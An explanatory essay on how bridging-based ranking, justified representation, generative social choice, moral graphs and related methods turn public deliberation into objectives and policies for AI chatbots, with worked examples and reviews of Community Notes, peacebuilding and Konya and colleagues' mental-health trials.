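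In an invented example, ten raters have ordinary leniency. Nine are at +1 on the scale and one is at −1. The general tendency μ is 0.2.

| | Note's position | Rating from the nine | Rating from the one | Average rating | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Bridging note | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

The averages are identical, but the threshold for showing a note was 0.40, so only the bridging note would appear.

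The software infers the scale from the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right, so a note has to bridge whichever divide best explains how this crowd rates. Wojcik and colleagues used a single scale because a second one explained little more. People may also divide along some other line, and a note gets no credit for bridging that divide when the method has only one scale.

Before computing the final scores, the software drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time and authors whose notes scored poorly, then refits the model. In the original data, these filters removed about half of the raters.

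### Between the average and the minimum

*Democratic Policy Development* criticises the score it used. Max-min takes no account of how large a segment is, and the least agreeable segment decides everything. The paper's appendix therefore gives a more general formula, a weighted average of the segments' agreement:

$$R_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i-a_{ij})}\,s_j^{\beta}\,a_{ij}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i-a_{ij})}\,s_j^{\beta}}$$

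Here *s*ⱼ is segment *j*'s share of the population and *b*ᵢ is the minimum, as before. A higher α gives more weight to the segments that like the statement least, and a higher β gives more weight to large segments.

Take a statement that 90% of one segment and 60% of another accept, where the segments are 80% and 20% of the population. With α = 5 and β = 1, the large segment's weight is *e*^(−1.5) × 0.8, or about 0.18. The small segment's weight is 0.2, so it counts for slightly more despite being a quarter of the size. The score is (0.18 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) / 0.38, or about 74%. Other settings give other answers for the same votes:

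| α | β | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 84% | overall agreement |
| 0 | ½ | 80% | larger segments count for more, but less than in proportion |
| 5 | 1 | 74% | reluctant segments get extra weight, and size still counts |
| 5 | 0 | 65% | reluctant segments get extra weight, and size is ignored |
| very large | 0 | 60% | max-min |

The mathematics does not favour any one row. Choosing a row is a judgement about fairness, because it decides how far a reluctant fifth of the population may hold back the other four fifths. The paper leaves that judgement open, and the organisers make it before any participant votes.

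### How far to trust the scores

Max-min protects a small group from a large one, but it scores each statement only by its lowest agreement rate and ignores the rest of the table. A statement with 95% agreement in nine segments and 50% in the tenth therefore ranks below one with 51% agreement in every segment, even if the tenth segment is tiny.

The lowest figure is unreliable because small segments give noisy estimates. In the vaccine table, the under-34 segment had 82 people. Even if all of them had voted on every statement, a result of 46% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The formula also takes the lowest of several such estimates. If exactly 55% of every age group agreed with a statement, the lowest result from three age segments of this size would average about 51%, purely by chance. Including religion and gender segments would lower the expected minimum further.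 The differences between 46%, 49% and 51% in that table may therefore be no evidence of which statement bridges better.

Adding segments can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. An organiser who checks only party might report 80% for a statement, while one who also checks age might find a segment at 50% and report that instead. Checking few traits hides divisions, but the low figures found by checking many are partly due to chance. For the final votes on its policies, *Democratic Policy Development* used segments of at least 100 people, which limits the noise but prevents it from examining smaller communities. Each segment was also based on a single trait, so a statement could do well among women and among religious people even if it did badly among religious women.

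Softening the minimum doesn't necessarily make the score less sensitive to sampling error. Suppose an unlucky sample puts the small segment in the worked example at 50% agreement instead of 60%. Overall agreement drops by 2 points, from 84% to 82%, while max-min drops by 10. The softened version with α = 5 and β = 1 also drops by 10, from 74% to 64%, because the small segment gains weight as its agreement falls.

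All this assumes real votes, but software predicted most of the votes behind a Remesh ranking. When the software misses a segment's distinctive view, the minimum comes out too high. Polis has less of this problem because it calculates each group's probabilities only from votes that members cast. However, the map that assigns people to groups depends on filled-in values for missing votes.

The ranking is also biased at the top, because an algorithm that picks the best few of a thousand uncertain scores tends to pick statements that scored too high by luck. A new vote in which everyone rates every finalist removes that advantage, which is a good reason to use the ranking only to draw up a shortlist.

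### Does it work on Community Notes?

The largest trial of bridging concerned notes on misleading Twitter posts, not objectives for AI. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed representative samples of the site's users in December 2021 and April 2022. They showed some people a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note, then asked both groups whether they agreed with the post's main claim.

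The December survey, with 7,387 people, compared ways of choosing notes. People who saw a note chosen by matrix factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by a simple supermajority of raters. Users also found the bridging notes more helpful than notes from the baseline methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Republicans were less happy with notes to begin with, so the larger gain among them is what one would hope for from a bridging method.

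These results probably overstate the algorithm's performance somewhat, because the team used the same survey to choose it from several candidates. In the April survey, with 15,935 people and new notes, the effect was 26%. That survey used a lower threshold for including notes, which may explain part of the drop, and it did not test a rival method. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, although nearly 80% of Democrats called the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. In separate experiments on the live site, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who saw no notes. This comparison shows that notes work, but not that bridging is the reason.

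Because the method is strict, few notes reach helpful status. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 did so. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share has been broadly falling since May 2024. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that 87.9% of notes on health posts never gather enough ratings for a verdict. Helpful notes are rarest in small language communities. *Community Notes* (2025) finds that an average of 10.9% of notes were rated helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes, while 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no notes rated helpful.

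Notes are also slow. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that successful notes take a median of 6.2 hours after being written to be rated helpful. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours from the original post, compared with 6.25 hours for a typical post to get half of its reposts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that only 13.5% of the notes that will eventually count as helpful are in place by the time a post has half of its reposts.

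X now lets AI agents submit notes, and in a field test raters scored AI-written notes higher than human ones on the same posts. Arora and colleagues conclude that the shortage has shifted from people who write notes to people who rate them. Notes can still be delayed, because a bridging score needs ratings from several sides and faster writing doesn't supply those. Reusing notes that have already passed is one way to save raters' time. Of 340 claims with helpful notes on X, Arora and colleagues found 140 repeated on another platform, Bluesky, and nearly half of the matching posts appeared after the note was ready.

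Most of these problems shouldn't carry over to a collective dialogue. Volunteers on X rate what they happen to see, whereas Remesh distributes votes evenly, so every statement gets some. It also doesn't matter much if a policy takes an extra day.

The findings on missing ratings and manipulation are more worrying. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. With 20,000 notes and ratings as sparse as on the real site, it left more than 40% unpublished in most conditions, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in leniency. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, but missing ratings, which collective dialogues also have, seem to cause much of the problem.

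The team then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently without coordinating, every helpful note stayed hidden. A coordinated group of about 20% could block all the helpful notes from one side while leaving the other side's untouched. If honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could block nearly all of them. The filter for bad raters stopped working at these levels because it judges raters by their agreement with the consensus, which the bad raters had shifted.

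These simulations show what an attack could do, but they aren't evidence that anyone has carried one out. Organisers of a dialogue also recruit their sample, which makes infiltration harder than on a site that takes volunteers. But an attack on max-min would need fewer people. In a sample of 1,000 with a segment of 100, ten people from that segment, or 1% of the sample, can lower a statement's score by 10 points by voting "disagree" against their real opinion.

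### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Community Notes is a test of whether bridging finds acceptable corrections of fact. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues tried bridging on demands and values. Between April and July 2024, during a war, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, to look for common ground among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, though few people involved expected to find much.

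The organisers recognised three sides instead of two: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who might not have felt at home in either of the other groups. Each side first held its own dialogue, with about 100 participants in total. They discussed their values, their hopes, and their "red lines", meaning acts they would not commit or accept from others. The organisers shared points of agreement from these dialogues with everyone to build trust. For instance, the Palestinians listed a call for forced displacement among the main things they would not accept, and the Israeli Jews listed talk of deporting Palestinians among the things they would not do.

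About 120 people then joined a shared dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English, with each statement machine-translated as it came in. The researchers selected statements using two of the scores described above. They took every statement whose max-min agreement passed a threshold, and added those with high general appeal and little slant under the Community Notes model, in case the predictions about small subgroups were wrong. A language model condensed the selection into short collective statements, and reviewers from both sides checked the wording.

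Finally, participants voted on all the collective statements, with no predicted votes. Counting the lowest of the three sides each time, the results included:

| Statement | Lowest agreement on any side |
|---|---|
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
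| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

All five demands to world leaders reached at least 90% support on every side, and all five messages to people in the region reached at least 84%. Because max-min treats each side as one unit, the organisers could admit everyone who wanted to take part without giving the largest side more influence. This is an advantage over ranking by total support when nobody can control turnout.

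These levels of agreement are impressive given the circumstances, but the participants had chosen to work for peace, and the researchers say the results don't describe Israelis and Palestinians in general. They also published only some of the statements, mostly ones meant for outside readers, so we don't know how many failed to win agreement. Nobody ranked the same statements by total support, so a majority vote among these 120 peacebuilders might also have ranked the statements about the ceasefire and the hostages first.

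## What does a search for agreement leave out?

Bridging-based ranking keeps the statements that every side can accept and drops the rest, including views that matter a great deal to the people who hold them. Suppose 30% of a sample strongly hold a view and everyone else rejects it. The view's max-min score is its support in the least favourable segment, which can't exceed its support in the whole sample. The score is therefore at most 30%, whichever trait the organisers use to divide the sample. It doesn't reflect how strongly the 30% feel, because it measures only whether people agree. The opposite view, which 70% hold, can also fail if most of its opponents belong to one religious group and few people in that group support it. In that case, neither view makes the list.

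A chatbot still has to respond when participants don't agree on what it should do. In the invented example of the distressed user, some participants wanted a relative to find out and others wanted the user to decide without being steered. If neither statement passes, the company's existing policy stays in force. If that policy is to keep such conversations private, the people who wanted privacy get their way over those who wanted a relative to know, although no vote decided between them. Leaving a question out of the public's objectives therefore favours whatever the developer had already chosen.

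The statements that do pass may be too vague to help. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that the shared principles from Huang and colleagues' public constitution included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, give the example of a forum shared by fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. The posts that both groups like may all be about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams, while most fans came to read about something else.

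### Giving each sizeable group a place on the list

One remedy comes from the theory of electing committees. If voters fill ten seats one by one with the most popular candidates, a united majority can take all ten. Justified representation is a condition that rules this out. Suppose *n* people approve or reject statements, and the organisers will select *k* of them. A group is large enough to deserve a statement if it has at least *n*/*k* members, and it is cohesive if all its members approve at least one statement in common. The condition requires that in every such group, at least one member approves something on the final list. If *A*ᵤ is the set of statements that person *u* approves and *S* is the list, then for every group *G*

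$$|G|\ge\frac{n}{k}\ \text{ and }\ \bigcap_{u\in G}A_u\neq\emptyset\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Big(\bigcup_{u\in G}A_u\Big)\cap S\neq\emptyset$$

Suppose ten people are choosing four statements about the distressed user. Seven want the chatbot to leave the user alone, and three want it to step in.

| Statement | Approvals from the seven | Approvals from the three |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation stays private | 7 | 0 |
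| The user decides without being steered | 7 | 0 |
| Nobody contacts the family without permission | 7 | 0 |
| The user can end the conversation at any time | 7 | 0 |
| A relative finds out | 0 | 3 |

Picking the four most widely approved statements selects all four that the seven like and none that the three like. If the two camps are the segments, max-min can't distinguish between the statements, because all five score zero. Under justified representation, a cohesive group needs at least 10/4 = 2.5 members to qualify for representation. The three qualify, so "a relative finds out" has to replace one of the other four. Total approvals fall from 28 to 24, and the seven still have three statements they like.

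The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it requires only that one member of the group approve of something on the list. If one of the three also approved of keeping the conversation private, the original list would satisfy the condition, even though it would still include nothing the other two approved of.

Revel and colleagues tested the guarantee on comments from two Remesh sessions about campus protests, each with about 300 participants. For each of ten questions, they picked the eight comments that ranked highest on each of three scores: total approval; max-min agreement across left, centre and right; and a Google classifier's rating of qualities such as reasoning and respect. With eight places to fill, a group needed roughly 38 people to deserve one. They then picked the comments again with an algorithm that first adds comments until every deserving group is represented, then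 fills the remaining places by score. The table gives the share of participants who approved none of the eight comments, and how far the guarantee lowered the list's average score.

| Ranking | Approved none, without guarantee | Approved none, with guarantee | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 18% | 5% | about 5% |
| Max-min | 15% | 4% | about 6% |
| Text classifier | 4% | 2% | about 15% |

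Max-min was barely better than plain popularity at giving everyone a comment they approved of, and it satisfied justified representation on only half of the questions. Comments can get reasonable approval from left, centre and right even if the same moderates in each group approve every time. Justified representation detects this because it doesn't use political labels. It considers any large enough group whose members all approve of the same comment, including groups that single-trait segments overlook, such as religious women.

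The loss of score was small because satisfying the guarantee never took more than two of the eight places. In theory, with max-min scores and no assumptions about how opinion divides, a list of eight could lose seven eighths of its score. But if everybody belongs to one of γ cohesive groups, one comment for each group is enough, and the best remaining comments fill the other *k* − γ places in a list of *k*. The list then keeps at least (*k* − γ)/*k* of the best possible score, which is five eighths for a list of eight with three groups. The 15% loss for the classifier probably comes from a flaw in the algorithm rather than from the requirement of representation, since the classifier's own top eight already satisfied the condition on every question.

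Software had predicted most of the votes, and Revel and colleagues used the same predictions both to choose the comments and to count who approved of them, so the real number of people left out could be higher. Revel and colleagues also re-ranked old comments, so no participant saw the new lists.

A list of comments can include both "the conversation stays private" and "a relative finds out", but a chatbot can't follow both in the same conversation. Justified representation is a good way to decide which concerns should reach the experts or the ballot, but it doesn't determine which should take priority when two conflict.

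### A slate in which each statement speaks for an equal share

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, drop the idea that one text should suit everybody. A language model writes a small slate of statements, which may contradict each other, and each statement represents an equal share of the participants. To get five statements from 100 people, the process works like this:

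1. Software looks for a statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible. It groups participants with similar views, has a language model draft a statement for each group, and predicts how every remaining participant would rate each draft.
2. The best draft joins the slate, and the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it leave the pool.
3. The software repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

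If the model wrote statements and predicted ratings perfectly, the slate would satisfy balanced justified representation. This means everyone can be matched to one statement on the slate, with equal numbers for each, so that no group of 20 or more would all give some other statement a certain rating or better while all rating their assigned statements below that level. The other statement can be anything someone could write, including one that no participant thought of.

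In a trial in August 2024, 100 Americans spent a median of 26 minutes writing about abortion, and the process turned their answers into five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 of them to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one felt less than "well" represented.

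That is a strong result on a subject where a single consensus statement would probably have contained little of substance, but it is less clear how much of it is due to the algorithm. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five representative statements, 78 of the 100 people rated their match that highly. With only one slate from each method, the six-person gap could easily be due to chance. The main advantage of the longer process may be that it has a definition of fairness that others can use to check the result. Fish and colleagues recommend such a check when the stakes are high. Participants would vote on the slate alongside statements from other participants, and the organisers would reject the slate if those votes revealed an underrepresented group.

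Equal shares also prevent a slate from making a minority opinion look more common than it is. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side satisfies ordinary justified representation, but a reader would think opinion was evenly split. The paper's method has a word limit and gives the nine people nine tenths of the words. On drug reviews and residents' suggestions for a city in Kentucky, it scored 10 to 40% higher than simpler methods. But GPT-4o did the scoring and nobody asked the people who had written the reviews and suggestions, so this is much weaker evidence than the abortion trial.

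An official who reads such a slate learns the main positions and roughly how many people hold each, but a developer would still have to decide which position the chatbot should take.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues object to bridging for a different reason. They think values depend on circumstances and people's values improve with experience, so looking for what everyone already accepts means choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Their alternative, the moral graph, maps which values people judge wiser than others in a given context.

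OpenAI funded a trial of the method with 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and party. Each participant chose one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. The messages were from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and a user asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

1. A chatbot asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the answer is a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good the rule protects, or for a story about a time when the participant lived by it.
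2. The chatbot writes a "values card", which lists what the participant pays attention to in such a choice and cares about for its own sake. One participant might start from "follow the word of the religious leader" and end with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience.
3. A language model writes short stories about someone who moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.
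4. If most readers say yes, software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context.
5. PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, scores the values. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other values that score well.

The result had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants agreed, for example, that igniting a child's curiosity is wiser than inspiring discipline. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, says that disagreement about direction led the team to drop only two of the 71 possible arrows that had enough votes. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its place was fair.

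Unlike bridging, this method lets a minority with relevant experience change the result if others recognise their knowledge. In the trial, "informed autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose to the top as PageRank took in more participants' judgements, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This finding concerns only one value and one question.

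The high level of agreement deserves some suspicion, because the language model wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and readers may have been agreeing with a well-told story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A good test would, for every pair of values, give half the readers a story in which the change goes the other way. The interview also changes the question. Someone who begins with "Abortion is murder" ends up describing how to treat a frightened girl, and people who disagree about abortion can agree on that. That may be the right question for a chatbot's reply, and people who began with slogans felt as well represented by their cards as anyone else. But the trial doesn't show that they would accept a model trained on the graph, because nobody had trained one. The Meaning Alignment Institute itself expects satisfaction to drop once the graph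 has consequences that some people dislike.

The moral graph also provides no recommendation when participants can't agree on which value is wiser, which happened about 4% of the time. In those cases, the model uses its own discretion. For disputes in which one side must lose, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest voting or separate personalised models.

### Letting the disagreement show in the answer

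A chatbot asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre can sometimes set out the main positions instead of taking a side. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines two measures of how well an answer does this. Coverage is the share of publicly supported views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that have public support. If people support four views and an answer gives five, including three of those four, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. An answer could get perfect coverage by listing every imaginable opinion, but its validity would be poor.

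Both numbers depend on who chose the four views. Someone has to decide whether a fringe medical theory counts as a reasonable view, and that decision can be as contentious as the original question. Organisers can limit their influence by taking the views from natural discussions. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a benchmark, PluralEval, that does this by grouping the opinions people express in crowd discussions.

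Covering several views is different from sounding moderate. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more views tended to score lower on political neutrality. A cautious centrist answer presumably leaves out the views of people on either side.

It is also unclear what counts as being represented. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model estimates how well answers to 60 questions represent particular users. Under the original instructions, the model judges whether a user would feel that the whole answer represents their view, which is a strange test for an answer that includes their opponents' views. The paper changes the instructions so that the model judges whether at least one perspective in the answer matches the user's. That seems fairer, but an answer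 could pass by giving the user's view one grudging sentence.

People may not want a survey of opinions. In the moral graph trial, participants judged it wiser to help users work out their own understanding than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. The distressed user about to leave a partner probably needs that kind of help too. And when people disagree about whether the model should take an action, such as alerting a relative, a model that only describes both positions has not taken it.

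### Several defaults and personal settings

A company can also let people have different chatbots. It could offer several ready-made defaults, such as one that draws on the user's religion and one that doesn't, or let each user adjust the settings. OpenAI says it is investing in personalisation partly because no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, and it describes CoVal, its dataset of public judgements on model replies, as a tool for understanding disagreement. Unlike the other methods, this approach can give the 30% what they want without taking anything from the 70%.

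Personalisation works when the effects fall mainly on the person who chooses. It doesn't settle a dispute over whether a chatbot should help someone track an ex-partner's movements, because the ex-partner doesn't control the settings. It also needs limits that are the same for everyone, so some of the disagreement returns over what those limits should be. OpenAI concedes that defaults remain powerful, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to change the settings before using the chatbot.

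The Meaning Alignment Institute wants one model that Republicans and Democrats can both consider wise, rather than separate models for separate groups. It fears that differently tuned models without shared values would serve whoever runs them in a race to the bottom in marketing and politics.

### Why start from agreement anyway?

A shared default applies to people who never chose it and can't easily avoid it, which is a good reason to require wide acceptance instead of a bare majority. Representation has a different purpose, and it guarantees places to groups regardless of what they want. If the list has eight places, any cohesive eighth of the participants can claim one, even if they are united by hostility to another group. Bridging keeps such demands out as long as the people they target form a segment.

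*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* defends bridging by comparing it to peace talks. Final peace agreements usually include trade-offs as well as points of consensus, but finding common ground first often makes the harder issues manageable. This claim is plausible and modest, since it treats agreement as the start of a negotiation. The paper's own policy processes had no stage at which opposing groups traded concessions. An organiser who relies on the comparison ought to plan for such a stage.

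The methods do different jobs, and a developer could use several of them on the same subject:

| Decision | Method that suits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A default or limit for everyone | bridging | replies to people in distress should be compassionate |
| Which concerns experts and voters consider | justified representation | a religious minority's worry gets onto the ballot |
| Telling decision-makers what the public thinks | generative social choice | five positions on contacting relatives |
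| How to help with a personal dilemma | moral graph | what to consider when someone may leave a partner |
| What to say about a public controversy | covering several views | arguments for and against a car ban |
| Choices that mainly affect the user | several defaults or settings | whether advice draws on the user's faith |

The question of whether a chatbot should ever alert a relative fits none of these rows well. The answer affects people other than the user, the chatbot needs one rule or at least one set of limits, and the public may stay divided even after long discussion. Somebody then has to bargain, hold a vote or simply decide. If the developer decides, it could at least publish the competing statements that failed, with each segment's support for them, so people can see whose view the default follows.

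## How do shared statements become objectives, and how much support do they win?

Ranking produces a list of statements in participants' own words. Many repeat each other, some combine several ideas, and few are precise enough for an engineer to use. Someone has to turn them into a short text and then ask the public whether it accepts that text. Andrew Konya and his co-authors have done this twice for chatbots. In 2023 they asked Americans what AI assistants should do, and 75 to 81% supported the resulting policies. In 2024 they asked what chatbots should achieve, and 96 to 98% supported the resulting objectives. They suspect the change of question explains the difference, but their evidence for this is weak.

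### The 2023 policies

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* covers medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each run took two weeks, cost $10,000, and included three dialogues.

1. A first group of 250 to 300 people discussed the topic, and software picked out the statements with the highest max-min agreement.
2. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, summarised those statements and drafted 30 to 40 policy clauses.
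3. Software matched each clause to the participant's statement that best justified it, and multiplied two numbers: how strongly the statement implied the clause, and the statement's bridging agreement. For a clause about linking to reputable medical sources, this gave 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
4. The organisers read the ranked clauses and chose 7 to 15 of them.
5. Experts, whom the organisers found through personal contacts, suggested revisions.
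6. A second group of 250 to 300 commented on the revised policy, and the organisers adjusted it again.
7. A third group of 1,000 voted on each clause and on the whole policy.

The experts' changes could be substantial. An early draft of the medical policy mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them. Doctors suggested ranking sources, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom, and the organisers added the ranking as a clause. In the final vote, 64% supported the clause, one of the lowest figures in that policy. Nobody voted on the vaguer version, so we can't tell whether the added detail reduced support.

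| Policy | Overall | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Lowest segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% | 70% (four segments, including women) |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% | 75% (non-Christian religious people) |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% | 72% (Republicans) |

The vaccine result is the most impressive because the organisers chose that topic for being politically divisive. A 15-point gap between the parties remained, but nearly three quarters of Republicans accepted a policy under which an assistant always suggests seeing a medical professional and explains how regulators approve vaccines.

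### The 2024 objectives

For the mental-health experiment, Konya and colleagues asked participants what should happen to the user, and left the chatbot's behaviour to experts. They divided conversations by how much danger the user was in, after interviews with mental-health professionals, and ran the process once for each of three domains. These are some of the objectives it produced:

| Domain | Objectives |
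|---|---|
| General information and everyday emotions | The user understands the issue or diagnosis better. The user does *not* develop harmful stereotypes about mental health. |
| Non-urgent problems | The user feels validated and reassured, leading to more confidence and hope. The user does *not* get a clinically inaccurate idea of mental health. |
| High risk, such as danger of self-harm | The user takes appropriate positive action to make the situation less urgent. The user avoids impulsive actions. The chatbot shows compassion. |

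In each domain the process had six steps.

1. About 300 people took part in a first dialogue and wrote statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Software predicted the missing votes.
2. The organisers divided the sample by nine traits, including party, religion, income and optimism about AI. They kept the statements that about half or more of the least favourable segment would accept.
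3. GPT-4 picked out the separate ideas in those statements and drafted objectives from them.
4. About seven mental-health professionals corrected the draft in a video workshop of up to two hours. They had to make the objectives clear enough to work with while staying faithful to what participants had written.
5. About 300 people in a second dialogue voted on each objective and on the whole set. They also ranked the good outcomes, the bad outcomes and the values.
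6. The organisers kept each objective that had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in its least favourable segment.

Konya and colleagues call these last two thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The final sets had five to seven objectives of each type, or 15 to 21 in total.

The rankings gave each objective a preference score. If people rank *N* objectives and *n*ᵢᵣ of them put objective *i* in place *r*, its score is

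$$u_i=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{N} n_{ir}\left(1-\frac{r-1}{N-1}\right)}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} n_{ir}}$$

With five objectives, a first-place ranking is worth 1, second place 0.75, and so on down to 0 for last. If 40 people rank an objective first, 30 rank it second and 30 rank it last, its score is (40 + 22.5 + 0) / 100, or 0.625.

Rankings can reveal differences that votes of support miss. In the peacebuilding project of Konya and colleagues, the five demands to world leaders had nearly equal levels of agreement, but all sides ranked the demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of hostages first. On a scale that gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, that demand scored 0.88, and no other demand scored above 0.33.

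### What the support figures measure

The 96 to 98% figures are support for each set as a whole. Someone who disliked two of seventeen objectives could still support the set, and an individual objective could pass with 76% support. Voters also judged each set before the organisers removed any objectives that failed, so the figures describe support for the experts' drafts, which may differ from the final lists.

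Each objective's support in its least favourable segment was between 92 and 96%. Konya and colleagues report a 3-point margin of error for these minimums, which seems too small for parts of a 300-person sample. In a segment of 60 people with 94% support, the margin would be about 6 points. Even so, probably no segment was hostile to the objectives. If true support were 97% in every segment, chance alone would push the lowest of many small segments down to about the level they found. The vote therefore provides no evidence that these objectives divide Americans by party, age, religion or any of the other traits.

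The final support is also much higher than step 2 required. A participant's statement could pass with approval from only half of its least favourable segment, yet the finished set had over 90% approval in every segment. Some statements presumably scored well above the minimum, and a vote on a whole set differs from a vote on one statement. But the rewriting may also have raised support, because when a language model merges five overlapping statements into one, the result is likely to be more general than any of the five. The organisers could have tested this by putting some of the original statements on the second ballot.

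### Separating wants from predictions

Konya and colleagues explain the high support differently, using the example of Alice, a member of the public judging a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. Alice wants the user to survive, so she prefers whichever reply she predicts will improve the user's chances. But she isn't a doctor, she may lack context, and a reply that sounds protective may backfire, so her choice of reply is poor evidence of what she wants.

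This is the normative-empirical conflation that led Ana and Ben, the invented voters in the first section, to disagree about a rule although they wanted the same thing. In that section's formula, a person's verdict on an action is a sum over all possible futures. Each term is a want, φ(*h*,*f*), multiplied by a predicted change in probability, Δp.

Nobody can ask Alice about every possible future, so Konya and colleagues use objectives as a substitute. Let φ(*j*,*f*) be 1 if future *f* achieves objective *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. How much Alice wants a future is then roughly the sum of how much she wants each objective that it achieves:

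$$\phi(h,f)\approx\sum_j \phi(h,j)\,\phi(j,f)$$

Putting this into the formula for the verdict and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\phi(h,a)\approx\sum_j \phi(h,j)\sum_f \phi(j,f)\,\Delta p_h(f\mid a)=\sum_j \phi(h,j)\,\Delta p_h(j\mid a)$$

The inner sum adds up the changes in probability across all futures where the objective comes true, so it equals the change in the objective's probability. Each term now concerns a single objective, so experts can replace Alice's predictions with their own without changing what she wants.

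Values such as compassion need a separate term, because they concern the action itself and not its results:

$$\phi(h,a)\approx\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{outcomes}}\phi(h,j)\,\Delta p_h(j\mid a)+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{values}}\phi(h,j)\,\phi(j,a)$$

Here φ(*j*,*a*) is how far the action upholds the value. This term contains no prediction to separate out. About a third of the objectives were values of this kind.

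According to the derivation, people can disagree about an action because they predict different results or because they want different things. Asking about objectives removes only the first kind of disagreement and can hide the second. Two more invented voters, Gita and Hugo, are considering whether a chatbot should alert a user's relative. They agree that an alert would raise the user's chance of being safe by 20 percentage points and lower the user's chance of staying in control by 40 points.

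| | Weight on safety | Weight on control | Verdict on the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 1 | 0.3 | 0.20 − 0.12 = +0.08 |
| Hugo | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.12 − 0.32 = −0.20 |

Both would vote for "the user is safe" and "the user stays in control", so both objectives would get 100% support. The two voters would still disagree about the alert, even though they make identical predictions. Konya and colleagues' method can't represent this difference. It sets the public's weight on every objective to 1 because nearly everyone supports them all. The preference scores show which objectives people put first, but the method uses them only to order the list.

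### Does the separation explain the rise in support?

Konya and colleagues compare their 96 to 98% support with the 76% for an earlier mental-health policy, and "suspect" that separating wants from predictions explains the difference. They had no control group, and nobody in 2024 voted on a policy for the same three domains, so the figures come from different questions put to different people in different years.

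The 76% is also an odd baseline. The 2023 project had no separate mental-health policy. The figure matches a single clause of the medical policy, which told the assistant to respond kindly to someone in a crisis, suggest a counsellor or helpline, and give contact details. Support for clauses in that policy seems to have been unusually low. *Democratic Policy Development* reports votes on some nearly identical clauses in the other two policies:

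| Clause | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccine information |
|---|---|---|---|
| These guidelines should be updated regularly | 74% | 92% | 88% |
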